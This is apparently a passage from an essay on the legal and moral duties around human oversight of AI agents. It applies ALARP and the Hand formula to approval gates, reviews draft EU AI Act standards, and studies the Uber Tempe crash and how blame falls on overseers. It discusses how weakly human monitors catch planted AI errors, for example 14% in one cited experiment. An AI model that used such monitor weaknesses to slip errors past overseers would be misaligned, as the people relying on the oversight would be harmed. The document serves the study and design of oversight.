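HSE, the safety regulator, uses this test across British workplaces. Its guide for inspectors, *ALARP "at a glance"*, explains how to judge whether risks are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Inspectors presume that an employer will adopt a safety measure, and the employer has to show why not. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously would not. Most cases need no calculation, because inspectors compare the employer's measures with recognised good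 practice. For a new technology, they start from whatever good practice exists and ask what else would reduce the risk.

HSE has no formula for when a disproportion becomes gross. As a rule of thumb, its staff start from figures that HSE gave to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s. Costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones before the disproportion counted as gross. The Office for Nuclear Regulation repeats these factors in its October 2025 guidance, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, but adds that there is no definitive legal guidance on the matter and that a calculation alone never proves that an employer has done enough.

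The test's legal basis is weaker than its long use suggests. *Legislation and proportionality*, an article in the safety magazine SHP, points out that the 1949 case was a compensation claim rather than a prosecution and predates the 1974 Act that HSE enforces. HSE now describes its 2001 guidelines for inspectors as historical and is reviewing them, though it does not intend to change the principles of its framework for deciding which risks are tolerable.

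The European Commission complained to the European Court of Justice (2007) that Britain required employers to ensure workers' safety only "so far as is reasonably practicable", whereas EU law imposed the duty without that qualification. According to the summary in *Commission v United Kingdom (Social Policy)*, the court held that the EU directive on workplace safety did not require employers to be liable without fault, and that the Commission had not made out its case. McDonald reported in the *New Law Journal* that the court's adviser, Advocate General Mengozzi, also wanted the case dismissed but took a narrower view of the defence. Stewart (2007), in *The Oracle has spoken*, complained of the judgment's "Delphic obscurity". The ruling shows that a duty limited to what is reasonably practicable can be compatible with one EU safety law, but it did not endorse any particular disproportion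 factor and did not concern AI.

### The Hand formula

American courts often judge whether someone was negligent by a formula from Judge Learned Hand. In 1947 he considered a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while the man in charge of it was ashore. In Hand's reasoning, failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. The formula began as a way to decide a staffing question, namely whether to keep someone on board.

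It sets d at 1, so it demands less than Asquith's test. It also usually requires the injured person to prove negligence, whereas the mine owner had to prove his excuse. The second difference may matter more with AI agents, because the deployer holds the records of how often the agent fails and an injured person may have none.

*Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a 2026 commentary by Htin in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, argues that the formula breaks down for AI oversight. Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool because it finds tumours in patterns that no doctor can see. Doctors then cannot check its output with their own senses, so B approaches infinity and nobody is negligent. Alternatively, a court may reason backwards from the harm and conclude that somebody must have been careless.

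But only one precaution, checking the image by eye, has an infinite burden. A biopsy or a warning that the scan is unlike those the tool learned from has an ordinary, finite burden, and the hospital can still be negligent for omitting it. Htin proposes a similar remedy. Deployers would have to design the overseer's role around what people can do, and train her for failures. Designers would have to show that people can oversee the system. Both would monitor the system and report failures, which would also give courts and insurers better estimates of P.

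Htin would place much of the burden on designers, because they can usually make a system easier to oversee more cheaply than all their customers together could. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume that the designer was negligent unless it could document that it had followed a recognised standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. This would help people who cannot see inside the system. But a designer could have complete documentation and still sell a system with an approval step at which people miss most dangerous actions. The share of deliberately planted errors that people catch would be better evidence of care than proof that the designer followed a process.

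### An illustration with a £1.5 million gate

The figures in this example are invented. A warehouse company uses an AI agent to direct its lifting machinery, and an overseer approves the agent's commands. The agent proposes a command that would endanger workers 40 times a year, and each one the overseer misses costs £50,000 in injuries. She catches 14%, about the same share as the testers in Anthropic's experiment. A better approval process, with a clearer screen and enough staff, would catch 60% and cost £1.5 million a year.

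| | Present gate | Better gate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught each year | 5.6 | 24 |
| Errors missed each year | 34.4 | 16 |
| Harm each year | £1,720,000 | £800,000 |

The better gate prevents £920,000 of harm but costs 1.63 times that, so it fails both plain cost-benefit analysis and the Hand formula. Under the factor of 3 that HSE staff start from for workers, the company would have to spend up to £2.76 million to prevent that harm, so it has a duty to provide the gate. A factor of 2 would also require it.

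HSE expects companies to check how far such a result depends on their guesses. At a factor of 3, the company must pay for the gate only if it catches at least 39% of errors. If it catches 35% rather than the salesman's 60%, it saves £420,000, and even three times that is less than its price. But if each error costs £85,000 rather than £50,000, the gate saves £1.56 million, and the company must pay for it even under plain cost-benefit analysis. It would therefore be well worth paying for a trial with planted errors before debating which factor to use.

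The answer also depends on what the company compares the better gate with. Suppose a simpler gate costs £300,000, catches 45% and prevents £620,000 of harm. The company must then provide at least the simpler gate under any of the tests. Moving from the simpler gate to the better one prevents another £300,000 of harm but costs another £1.2 million, four times the benefit. At a factor of 3, the better gate is therefore reasonably practicable compared with the present gate but not compared with the simpler one.

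ONR's guidance is to weigh each *further* measure against the risk it would remove, which favours stopping at the simpler gate. But the guidance also says inspectors should look for comparisons that start with the safest option, and expect companies to choose the safest one that is reasonably practicable. Starting from the cheapest option makes sense if the company will spend the £1.2 million on something that protects workers better, such as fencing off the machinery. The case for starting from the safest option is stronger if the company will keep the money.

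The factor of 3 was meant for physical risks to workers, and no regulator has set one for unfair rejections. There is still a reason to give harm extra weight in the recruitment case, because the chain keeps the savings while the applicants, who never agreed to this arrangement, bear most of the harm.

### The AI Act and its unfinished standards

The AI Act departs from both tests by requiring, in Article 14, that oversight measures be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider must build measures into the system where "technically feasible" and enable overseers to understand and stop the system "as appropriate and proportionate".

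"Commensurate" ties the amount of oversight to the danger, without reference to cost. "Technically feasible" excuses a provider from what engineers cannot build, but not obviously from what is merely expensive. Cost fits most naturally under "proportionate", since EU lawyers generally use that word for weighing a burden against its purpose. The warehouse company cannot determine from any of these words whether £1.5 million is too much. Article 9 also requires the provider to reduce the remaining risk to a level it can judge acceptable, again without a number.

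Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. A provider that follows a European standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal. The standard on human oversight isn't ready. The German standards body published the draft, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026)). Its table of contents, also from DIN, includes:

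- how much time an overseer has to react, and what to do when nobody can intervene in real time
- overload and conflicts in the overseer's work
- testing for automation bias
- functions to disregard, override or reverse an output and bring the system to a safe state
- limits on residual risk where the deployer carries out the oversight measures.

The items on overload and residual risk could matter most to the recruitment officer. A firm limit on how much risk the provider may leave to the deployer's reviewers would support her complaint about the 24 seconds.

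A companion standard may weaken that limit. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. Two companies that sell nearly identical recruitment agents could therefore both follow the standard while tolerating very different numbers of unfair rejections.

The standard for providers' quality management is further along. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records its approval in June, but the catalogue still lists it as "not harmonized", so following it does not yet bring the legal presumption. Luxembourg's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, from Portail Qualité, lists it as published and the human oversight standard as still under development. Providers can use interim advice such as the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

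The standards bodies have been trying to speed up their work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets a draft skip the formal vote if it gets a positive response in its enquiry. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. A flaw that commenters notice could therefore remain in the first edition, which providers will use when the duties begin. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the drafting more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

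### Catastrophes and harms without a price

All these calculations need an estimate of the expected harm, which for the worst harms may be little more than a guess. Suppose an AI agent at a chemical plant could cause a disaster costing £10 billion. The expected loss is £1 million a year if the annual chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, but only £100,000 if it is 1 in 100,000. A stop control that removes the danger for £500,000 a year passes the Hand test on the first estimate and fails it on the second, and a few years of trouble-free operation cannot show which estimate is right.

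With the factor of 10 for high public risks, the company must adopt the control on either estimate. A large factor therefore gives people's safety extra weight and also protects them against a mistake in the probability. This fits the older case law quoted by HSE, in which a judge remarked that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have. But the protection fails if the estimate is wrong by a factor of 100, so a company that can't defend its figures to within that range shouldn't base its decision on them.

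Other harms are common enough to count but hard to value in money. An agent that rejects a job applicant because of her disability wrongs her even if she finds a better-paid job the next day. Counting only her lost wages would miss most of what is objectionable. The draft risk management standard has an annex on setting acceptable levels for interference with fundamental rights. It seems sensible to set such a level first and then choose the cheapest way of meeting it. Otherwise a deployer could justify discrimination by showing that preventing it is expensive.

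### Costs that the designer created

Suppose a designer could have built a hold function into its recruitment agent for £50,000, and the function would have prevented £150,000 of harm over the product's life. The designer left it out. Adding it now would cost £600,000, because the designer would have to rebuild the agent's connection to every customer's email. If the designer must spend up to three times the value of the harm prevented, the limit is £450,000. Adding the function is therefore no longer reasonably practicable, even though the designer clearly had a duty to include it at the start.

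HSE partly anticipates this in its *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable*, under which inspectors examine the choice of design from the first concept onwards. The designer was therefore already in breach when it chose an agent without a hold. As with the man at the cinema, becoming unable to fulfil the duty later doesn't cancel the earlier fault.

The designer's duty today is less clear. A regulator could refuse to count the extra £550,000, since the designer caused it. But that would mean spending £600,000 to prevent £150,000 of harm, and the money might protect more applicants elsewhere. HSE accepts that modernising old equipment is sometimes not reasonably practicable, but still expects partial upgrades or alternatives. For example, the designer could pay for a simpler delay on each customer's mail server and compensate the applicants whom the missing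 hold would have protected. It should have to do more if it left the function out to save money than if nobody knew at the time that it was needed.

A designer may also argue that it will soon replace the agent anyway. ONR may accept this argument for an ageing nuclear plant only if the plant's closing date is irrevocably fixed. A designer that relies on this argument should likewise have to fix the date when it will switch the agent off.

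### Small firms

ONR holds every company to the same standard whatever its size, and does not consider whether it can afford a measure. But a measure prevents fewer errors at a small firm, so the firm may not have to adopt it. A warehouse with a tenth of the activity has four dangerous errors a year, so the better gate would save it £92,000. If the gate still costs £1.5 million, the cost is 16 times the benefit, and the firm doesn't have to provide it even at a factor of 10. If the cost is mainly reviewers' wages, it falls with the number of commands, and the firm has to provide the gate just as the large company does.

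Workers at the small warehouse may find this hard to accept. Each faces the same danger as a worker at the large one but gets less protection, only because fewer colleagues share the danger. HSE guards against this to some extent by requiring employers to consider the risk to each individual as well as the total. The designer can do more by building the gate once for £1.5 million and selling it to 100 small firms. Each firm would then pay £15,000 plus the wages of whoever staffs the gate, and the measure may become reasonably practicable for all of them.

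The European drafts also generally do not lower the standard for small firms. The risk management draft applies to providers of any size. The quality management standard lets a provider adapt its procedures to its size, but the provider must still ensure the level of protection that the law requires.

### Good practice that changes within months

Relying on good practice works well for scaffolding, where methods change slowly. HSE establishes good practice by discussing it with employers, trade unions and others, and warns inspectors not to demand a measure just because a few employers have adopted it. The draft risk management standard similarly defines the "state of the art" as what people now generally accept as good practice, which need not include the latest research.

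AI oversight changes faster than ONR reviews its guidance. Anthropic replaced routine human approvals with an automated check as its default within a few months in 2026, whereas ONR plans to review its October 2025 guidance in January 2029. A deployer that waits for consensus could keep its overseers working at a weak checkpoint for years after better ones become available, while one that copies every new method may install something untested and have to retrain its overseers each time.

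Htin suggests tying the duty to known failures. Once a public database has recorded a type of failure often enough, a designer could no longer claim not to know about it, and because designers can usually send out a fix online, they would have little excuse for delay. This is a good trigger for fixing faults, but deployers also need one for falling prices. If an automated check cuts the cost of the better gate from £1.5 million to £300,000, the warehouse company also has a duty to provide it under the Hand formula, even though nobody has discovered a new danger. The company should therefore redo the calculation after every significant update to the agent and after every serious failure. A court can then judge the company by what it knew or could have found out at its last review.

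### When no more is practicable and it still isn't enough

Suppose the warehouse company installs the better gate and 16 dangerous errors a year still get through. A second reviewer on every command would stop eight of them, saving £400,000, but would cost £4 million. That is ten times the benefit, so at a factor of 3 the company need not pay for it. The company has built all the oversight it can reasonably build, but the calculation does not show that 16 dangerous errors a year are acceptable.

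ONR treats whether a risk is acceptable separately from whether a company has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. A risk may remain unacceptable even after the company has done so. If a further measure is cheap, the company may have to take it even when the risk is already at a level that most people accept in daily life.

| | A further measure is reasonably practicable | No further measure is |
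|---|---|---|
| **The remaining risk is acceptable** | Take the measure anyway | Continue, and review regularly |
| **The remaining risk is too high** | Take it, and restrict the system in the meantime | Restrict the system further or stop it |

In the bottom right corner, the deployer can no longer justify the risk by pointing to the price of more oversight. It may be excused from building more capacity, but it can still protect the people at risk by using the system less. The warehouse, for example, could keep the agent away from areas where people work. ONR expects the operator of an ageing plant to stop operating it if the risk is intolerable, unless there is no safer alternative.

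Deciding what risk is acceptable requires comparing it with something other than the price of the next safeguard. The warehouse company could use the number of workers hurt when people directed the machinery, or the number hurt in similar warehouses without an agent. The target should not be zero, as HSE tells its inspectors, because only stopping an activity removes all its risk. But a company that profits from the agent has a motive to set the acceptable level too high. The new quality management standard includes an annex on consulting affected people about their fundamental rights. Regulators could go further and make providers publish the level of risk they have chosen and the catch rates that overseers achieve in tests, so that workers and applicants can see how much risk the company has decided they should tolerate.

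## How far added capacity makes the overseer's duty fair

Even the best oversight a deployer can reasonably provide will miss some errors, and people will then ask whether the overseer is to blame. A deployer that gave her enough time, a clear screen and a working stop button has a stronger case for blaming her than one that gave her only a name and a score. Many overseers probably get something in between, as the operator did in the best-documented case.

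### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was alone behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States but does not assign legal blame.

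Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it never correctly predicted her path. Uber had not programmed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. The software registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second, a pause Uber had designed to filter out false alarms and let the operator take control. But according to Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022), the car did not alert Vasquez until 0.2 seconds before impact.

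Uber had also removed two safeguards. One was Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking, which Uber switched off in self-driving mode because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. The emergency braking alone avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

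The other safeguard was a second operator. Until the autumn of 2017 each car carried two, one to watch the road and one to log what the system did. After a new tablet made logging easier, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Uber says cost was not a factor. Its competitor Cruise used two people (Fortune, 2019). A former Uber employee who trained the operators told Wired that his colleagues were "very uneasy" about the change. Five days before the crash, a manager in the self-driving truck division emailed executives to ask for the second operator back.

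A camera in each car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

Those recordings show that she looked down for about a third of the trip, including most of the last six seconds. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a work messaging program on a second phone. The NTSB ruled out fatigue and inexperience. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

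The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its lack of measures against *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails, as contributing factors. Uber made large changes before it resumed testing, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh:

| | Before the crash | From December 2018 |
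|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off in self-driving mode | On |
| Checks on attention | Occasional review of recordings | A chime when the operator looks away for several seconds, and a report to a supervisor |
| Time at the wheel | Up to 10 hours | Up to four hours a shift, with a break after two |
| Top speed in tests | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Uber made these changes within nine months, which strongly suggests that they had been reasonably practicable before, although it was also testing far less.

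The criminal law treated the company and the operator differently. In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, in a letter that gave no reasons (Polk 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation (Newsday 2023). Uber did settle with Herzberg's family and close its Arizona testing programme (Meyer 2019).

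Uber required Vasquez to watch the road and also to do the logging that a colleague used to do, and the logging sometimes required her to look away. A prosecutor nevertheless told the court that she "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

### Blame that lands on the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the person closest to it can absorb the blame, even if that person had little control over what it did. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing in a crash. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island accident and the 2009 crash of an Air France airliner.

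Ben Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019) examines how people come to be liable for decisions they don't control. He calls a system "quasi-automation" if it decides almost everything and a person only rubber-stamps the result. Some laws restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, so an organisation can escape them by adding a person, however little that person can do. Wagner's examples are self-driving cars, border searches based on passenger records, and social media moderation. He wants the law to count a person's involvement only if it is meaningful, which requires things like enough time and the authority to change the decision.

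The Tempe crash partly fits both accounts. Uber controlled the software, the brakes and the staffing, yet only Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat, was convicted. But she had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and a clear view of the road, so she was more than a rubber stamp. If she had been watching the road and the crash had happened anyway, the moral crumple zone would describe her position almost perfectly.

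The NTSB's emphasis on how badly people supervise self-driving cars does not clearly contradict its conclusion that Vasquez caused the crash, although the website Visual Expert argues that it does. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe and could be nearly certain that some of them would look away at a bad moment, which gave it a reason to put a second person in the car. That does not show that each operator was unable to look up. People have little control over whether their minds drift after hours of uneventful driving, but looking down at a phone for 26 seconds, as the NTSB found that Vasquez did earlier in the trip, is much more like a choice.

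### Matching responsibility to ability

Frank Flemisch and colleagues proposed a rule in 2012 for sharing work between people and machines. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, apply it to AI. It puts three things in order:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A person should answer only for tasks that she has the authority to perform, and should have authority only over tasks that she is able to perform. Ability includes skill, but also information, tools and time. A car that alerts its driver only at the last second limits her ability, however well she drives. A hiring manager may have the final say over every candidate but only sign off on what the AI recommends. He then has authority without ability, which breaks the rule. Making him responsible as well would break it again, because he would answer for a task he is not able to perform.

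Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that only humans can be responsible. So the engineers and managers who shaped an operator's job have to answer for whatever exceeds her ability. This agrees with Rooksby's objection that an employee cannot guarantee equipment and colleagues she does not control.

The rule sets a ceiling on responsibility. It does not settle what an overseer owes when she has some ability but too little, which is the usual case. The answer follows fairly directly from "ought implies can":

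| Her capacity to stop this error | Her duty | If the error gets through |
|---|---|---|
| None | No duty to stop it, though she should report that she can't | No blame for the harm |
| Partial | To try, using what she has | Blame if she didn't try, but less for the harm than with full capacity |
| Full | To take the care that the job requires | Ordinary responsibility |

The grades apply to individual errors, not to the overseer as a whole. On a single day, the recruitment officer may have full capacity over a rejection she has six minutes to review, partial capacity over one she has to skim, and none over an email sent before her shift.

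Blame should be lower with partial capacity because doing the right thing is harder. There is also a matter of evidence. In poor conditions, a missed error reveals very little about the person who missed it. Suppose that four overseers in five are careful, and that the conditions are so bad that careful ones miss 86% of errors, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, while careless ones miss 98%. If a manager knows only that an overseer missed an error, the chance that she was careless is

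(0.2 × 0.98) / (0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.86) ≈ 22%

That is hardly more than the 20% he would have assumed before. Now suppose that better conditions let careful overseers catch nine errors in ten, while careless ones still miss nine in ten. The chance becomes

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

These figures are invented, but in general, the more a deployer does to help careful people succeed, the more a failure suggests carelessness. Even then, three in ten of the overseers who missed something in this example had been careful, so the manager has grounds to investigate but not yet to punish.

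In Vasquez's case, a camera recorded where she was looking. She had partial capacity to oversee the car. On the NTSB's account, she did not try to use it, and by the last second she could do nothing because she had chosen to look down. She was to blame for that choice. But she is less to blame for Herzberg's death than a driver who did the same in an ordinary car, because an ordinary car would have had its emergency braking on. If her lawyers are right that she was reading work messages, she is even less to blame, since Uber would have been giving her something to read while she was supposed to be watching.

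Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, also argued in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* that the grand jury should have compared her with a reasonable person monitoring an automated car, not with an ordinary driver. Much of this defence document is one-sided, but it seems right on this point. Watching a machine drive the same loop for the 73rd time is a different task from driving, and people are worse at it. The fairer comparison still would not clear her, because she spent a third of the trip looking down, which a reasonable monitor would not do.

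Uber's faults reduce the safety driver's blame only where they made her job harder or hid something she needed to know. According to Kratter and Morrison, for example, she did not know that Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic braking. The size of Uber's faults does not by itself reduce her blame, because two people can both be fully at fault for the same harm, as when each leaves a gate open and a horse escapes.

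### Problems that remain when capacity is full

Even if the retail chain now gives its officer everything she needs, she will still miss some unfair rejections. If she catches 99 in every 100, the chance that she catches all of the next 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chain can therefore fairly require care from her, but not a perfect record. When it decided to rely on her, it knew that a reviewer of her quality would let some unfair rejections through. It should put those right at its own expense, without first having to find her at fault.

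Having the capacity to do the job doesn't show that Vasquez agreed to it, either. When Uber hired her in June 2017, its test cars carried two people, and it first trained her for the logging role. In October it switched her to working alone. She could have resigned, but she would have given up a lot. Operators earned about $20 to $24 an hour with full benefits, and many had come from cleaning or delivery work. Wired quotes an operator who called it among the best jobs he had ever had.

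A person can have a duty that she never agreed to. If a cleaner sees an AI agent sending threats to customers and the stop button is beside her, she ought to press it, which takes only a second. Watching a screen attentively for eight hours a day is a much heavier burden, and it is hard to see how anyone could owe that without having accepted it. An employer can make acceptance more genuine by letting an overseer turn the role down, or return to her old one, on the same pay. Uber took a step towards this after the crash, when it let any employee raise a safety concern and ask for testing to stop.

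The chain keeps the savings from its agent, while the officer carries the risk of a mistake that could end her career. Enough capacity makes it fair to expect her to do the job well, but not to make her bear the losses when she honestly fails. The chain can take most of that burden off her by compensating applicants itself, insuring her against claims and paying for her defence. She would still face discipline for not trying, so this protection should not make her careless. It would only remove the fear of paying for errors that careful people also make. No employer can serve a criminal sentence for her, which is a reason for prosecutors to reserve charges for serious carelessness.

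### Measures that only move the blame

Deployers could exploit the graded account. If more capacity brings more responsibility, a company can give an overseer something that only looks like capacity, then blame the overseer for failing to use it. Uber's garage had a poster of a driver looking at a phone, with the words "It Can Wait". According to Wired, the operator who designed it was later fired for taking a photo at the wheel. He and another dismissed operator said they would never have done it with a colleague in the car. Both had an interest in saying so, but their claim is easy to believe.

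The camera is a more troubling example. Supervisors seldom looked at the recordings, so it did little to keep operators' eyes on the road, but after the crash the recordings provided detailed evidence against one operator. Nothing suggests that Uber installed the camera for this purpose. Still, until the company added a chime that sounded while the operator could still look up, the camera made operators easier to blame without making a crash less likely.

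A deployer should therefore get credit only for measures that change what overseers catch or do. It can test a measure by planting errors before and after introducing it. If the officer signs a new policy on careful reviewing and still catches 14% of the errors, she has no more capacity than before, and her responsibility should not grow. The deployer holds the records, so it should have to show that the measure worked.

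Overseers may not notice when they are given a useless control. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone. On each of ten short flights, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on the participant's group, it left six, four, two or one available. The right action was among those left on nine of the flights, but on the tenth every action led to a crash.

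Afterwards the participants rated how responsible they were for the crash. Those with a single option felt less responsible than the others, and felt that they had less influence on the crash and understood it less. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups, so people who felt less responsible did not hold the developer more responsible. The researchers did not ask about the deployer.

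Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But on the last flight, when nobody in any group could have saved the drone, people with two or more buttons still felt more responsible for it than people with one. (Those with more buttons had also crashed more drones on earlier flights, which may have influenced their answers.) The feeling may depend on having buttons to choose from rather than on whether any of them works. If so, a deployer could make its overseers accept blame by adding a second useless button. The researchers warn designers against such pseudo-choices.

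Performance improved only in the group given one option, which participants could accept or refuse. Participants rejected every available action in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues therefore ask whether the law should require a human at all when the safest design leaves her nothing to decide. They tested laypeople in a simulation with an AI that was almost always right, so the result may not carry over to trained overseers of a system that often errs. The result also concerns how responsible people felt, and an overseer can feel guilty about something that was not her fault.

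### Green's case for institutional oversight

Ben Green opposes relying on the individual overseer as the main safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms, although the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. He argues that such policies also do harm, because they make flawed algorithms look safe and let the agencies that use them and the companies that sell them avoid answering for the results.

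Green proposes *institutional oversight* in two stages. Before anyone starts overseeing an algorithm, the agency that wants to use it must justify using one at all and produce evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public then reviews this justification through a democratic process, and the agency may not adopt the algorithm without approval.

Arizona had nothing like this. A 2015 order by its governor let companies test self-driving cars without applying for permission, as long as somebody could direct the car if necessary. The NTSB recommended that the state require companies to submit an application with a plan for managing inattentive operators, and have a group of experts assess the application before issuing a permit. This is close to Green's proposal, except that experts would do the reviewing instead of the public. Reviewers would have had good reason to ask why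 Uber wanted one person in the car when it had previously used two.

One objection to relying on review committees is that they approve a car months before a woman steps into the road, when someone or something has to react within seconds. The Tempe case weakens this objection, because a machine could probably have reacted in time. The objection is stronger when nobody foresaw the error, because no designer has built an automatic response, and a person who notices that something is wrong may be the only protection left.

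Green's proposal can accommodate that person, because it allows human oversight that the evidence supports. The two approaches are compatible if each party is responsible for what it can control: the institution for making the job one that a person can do, and the overseer for doing it. If the retail chain's officer misses an unfair rejection, an investigator should look at her tested catch rate and her workload before examining her own conduct.

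Institutional review can also become a token measure. A company whose plan has passed may point to the approval when something goes wrong, and officials who want its jobs may not examine the plan closely. Green writes about governments, so a retail chain would need a substitute for democratic approval, such as a regulator's permit or a vote by its employees' representatives. Whoever reviews the plan should check after a few months whether overseers catch what the company predicted they would.

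### What a let-down overseer is owed

If the chain never gave the officer the time she needed and she missed an unfair rejection, the chain owes the applicant a remedy. It also owes the officer something, because it put her in a position where she was likely to fail.

Any judgment of an overseer's failure should begin with an accurate account of the conditions she worked in. Kratter and Morrison complained that the grand jury never heard that Uber had recently removed the second operator or that its software made no allowance for jaywalkers. These facts might not have changed the indictment, but an overseer cannot defend herself without such information, and her employer usually holds it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want organisations to log the human decisions behind a system's design, use and policy. The most useful entry for an overseer might be the one that records who set her workload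 and who had warned against it.

The chain also has little standing to condemn her. An applicant may fairly ask why nobody read his application, but a manager who allowed her 24 seconds for it is in no position to complain that she didn't read it. If he dismisses her over it, he repeats the original wrong. An overseer needs protection from reprisal when she steps in, and that protection should therefore also cover honest failures to step in. During an inquiry, she should keep her pay and have a lawyer, as well as counselling if somebody has died. Uber suspended Vasquez after the crash and laid her off when it closed its Tempe operation two months later.

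Before anyone returns to the job, the chain has to fix the job or stop the rejections that depended on it. Otherwise the chain is asking the officer, or her replacement, to accept a risk that it now knows about in detail.

How much she can claim depends on whether she tried. An officer who checked as many applications as she could has a claim to all of this, and to a clear statement that the failure was not hers. One who spent the day watching television has no claim to keep her job, but she should still get the records, and her penalty should take account of what her employer had removed.
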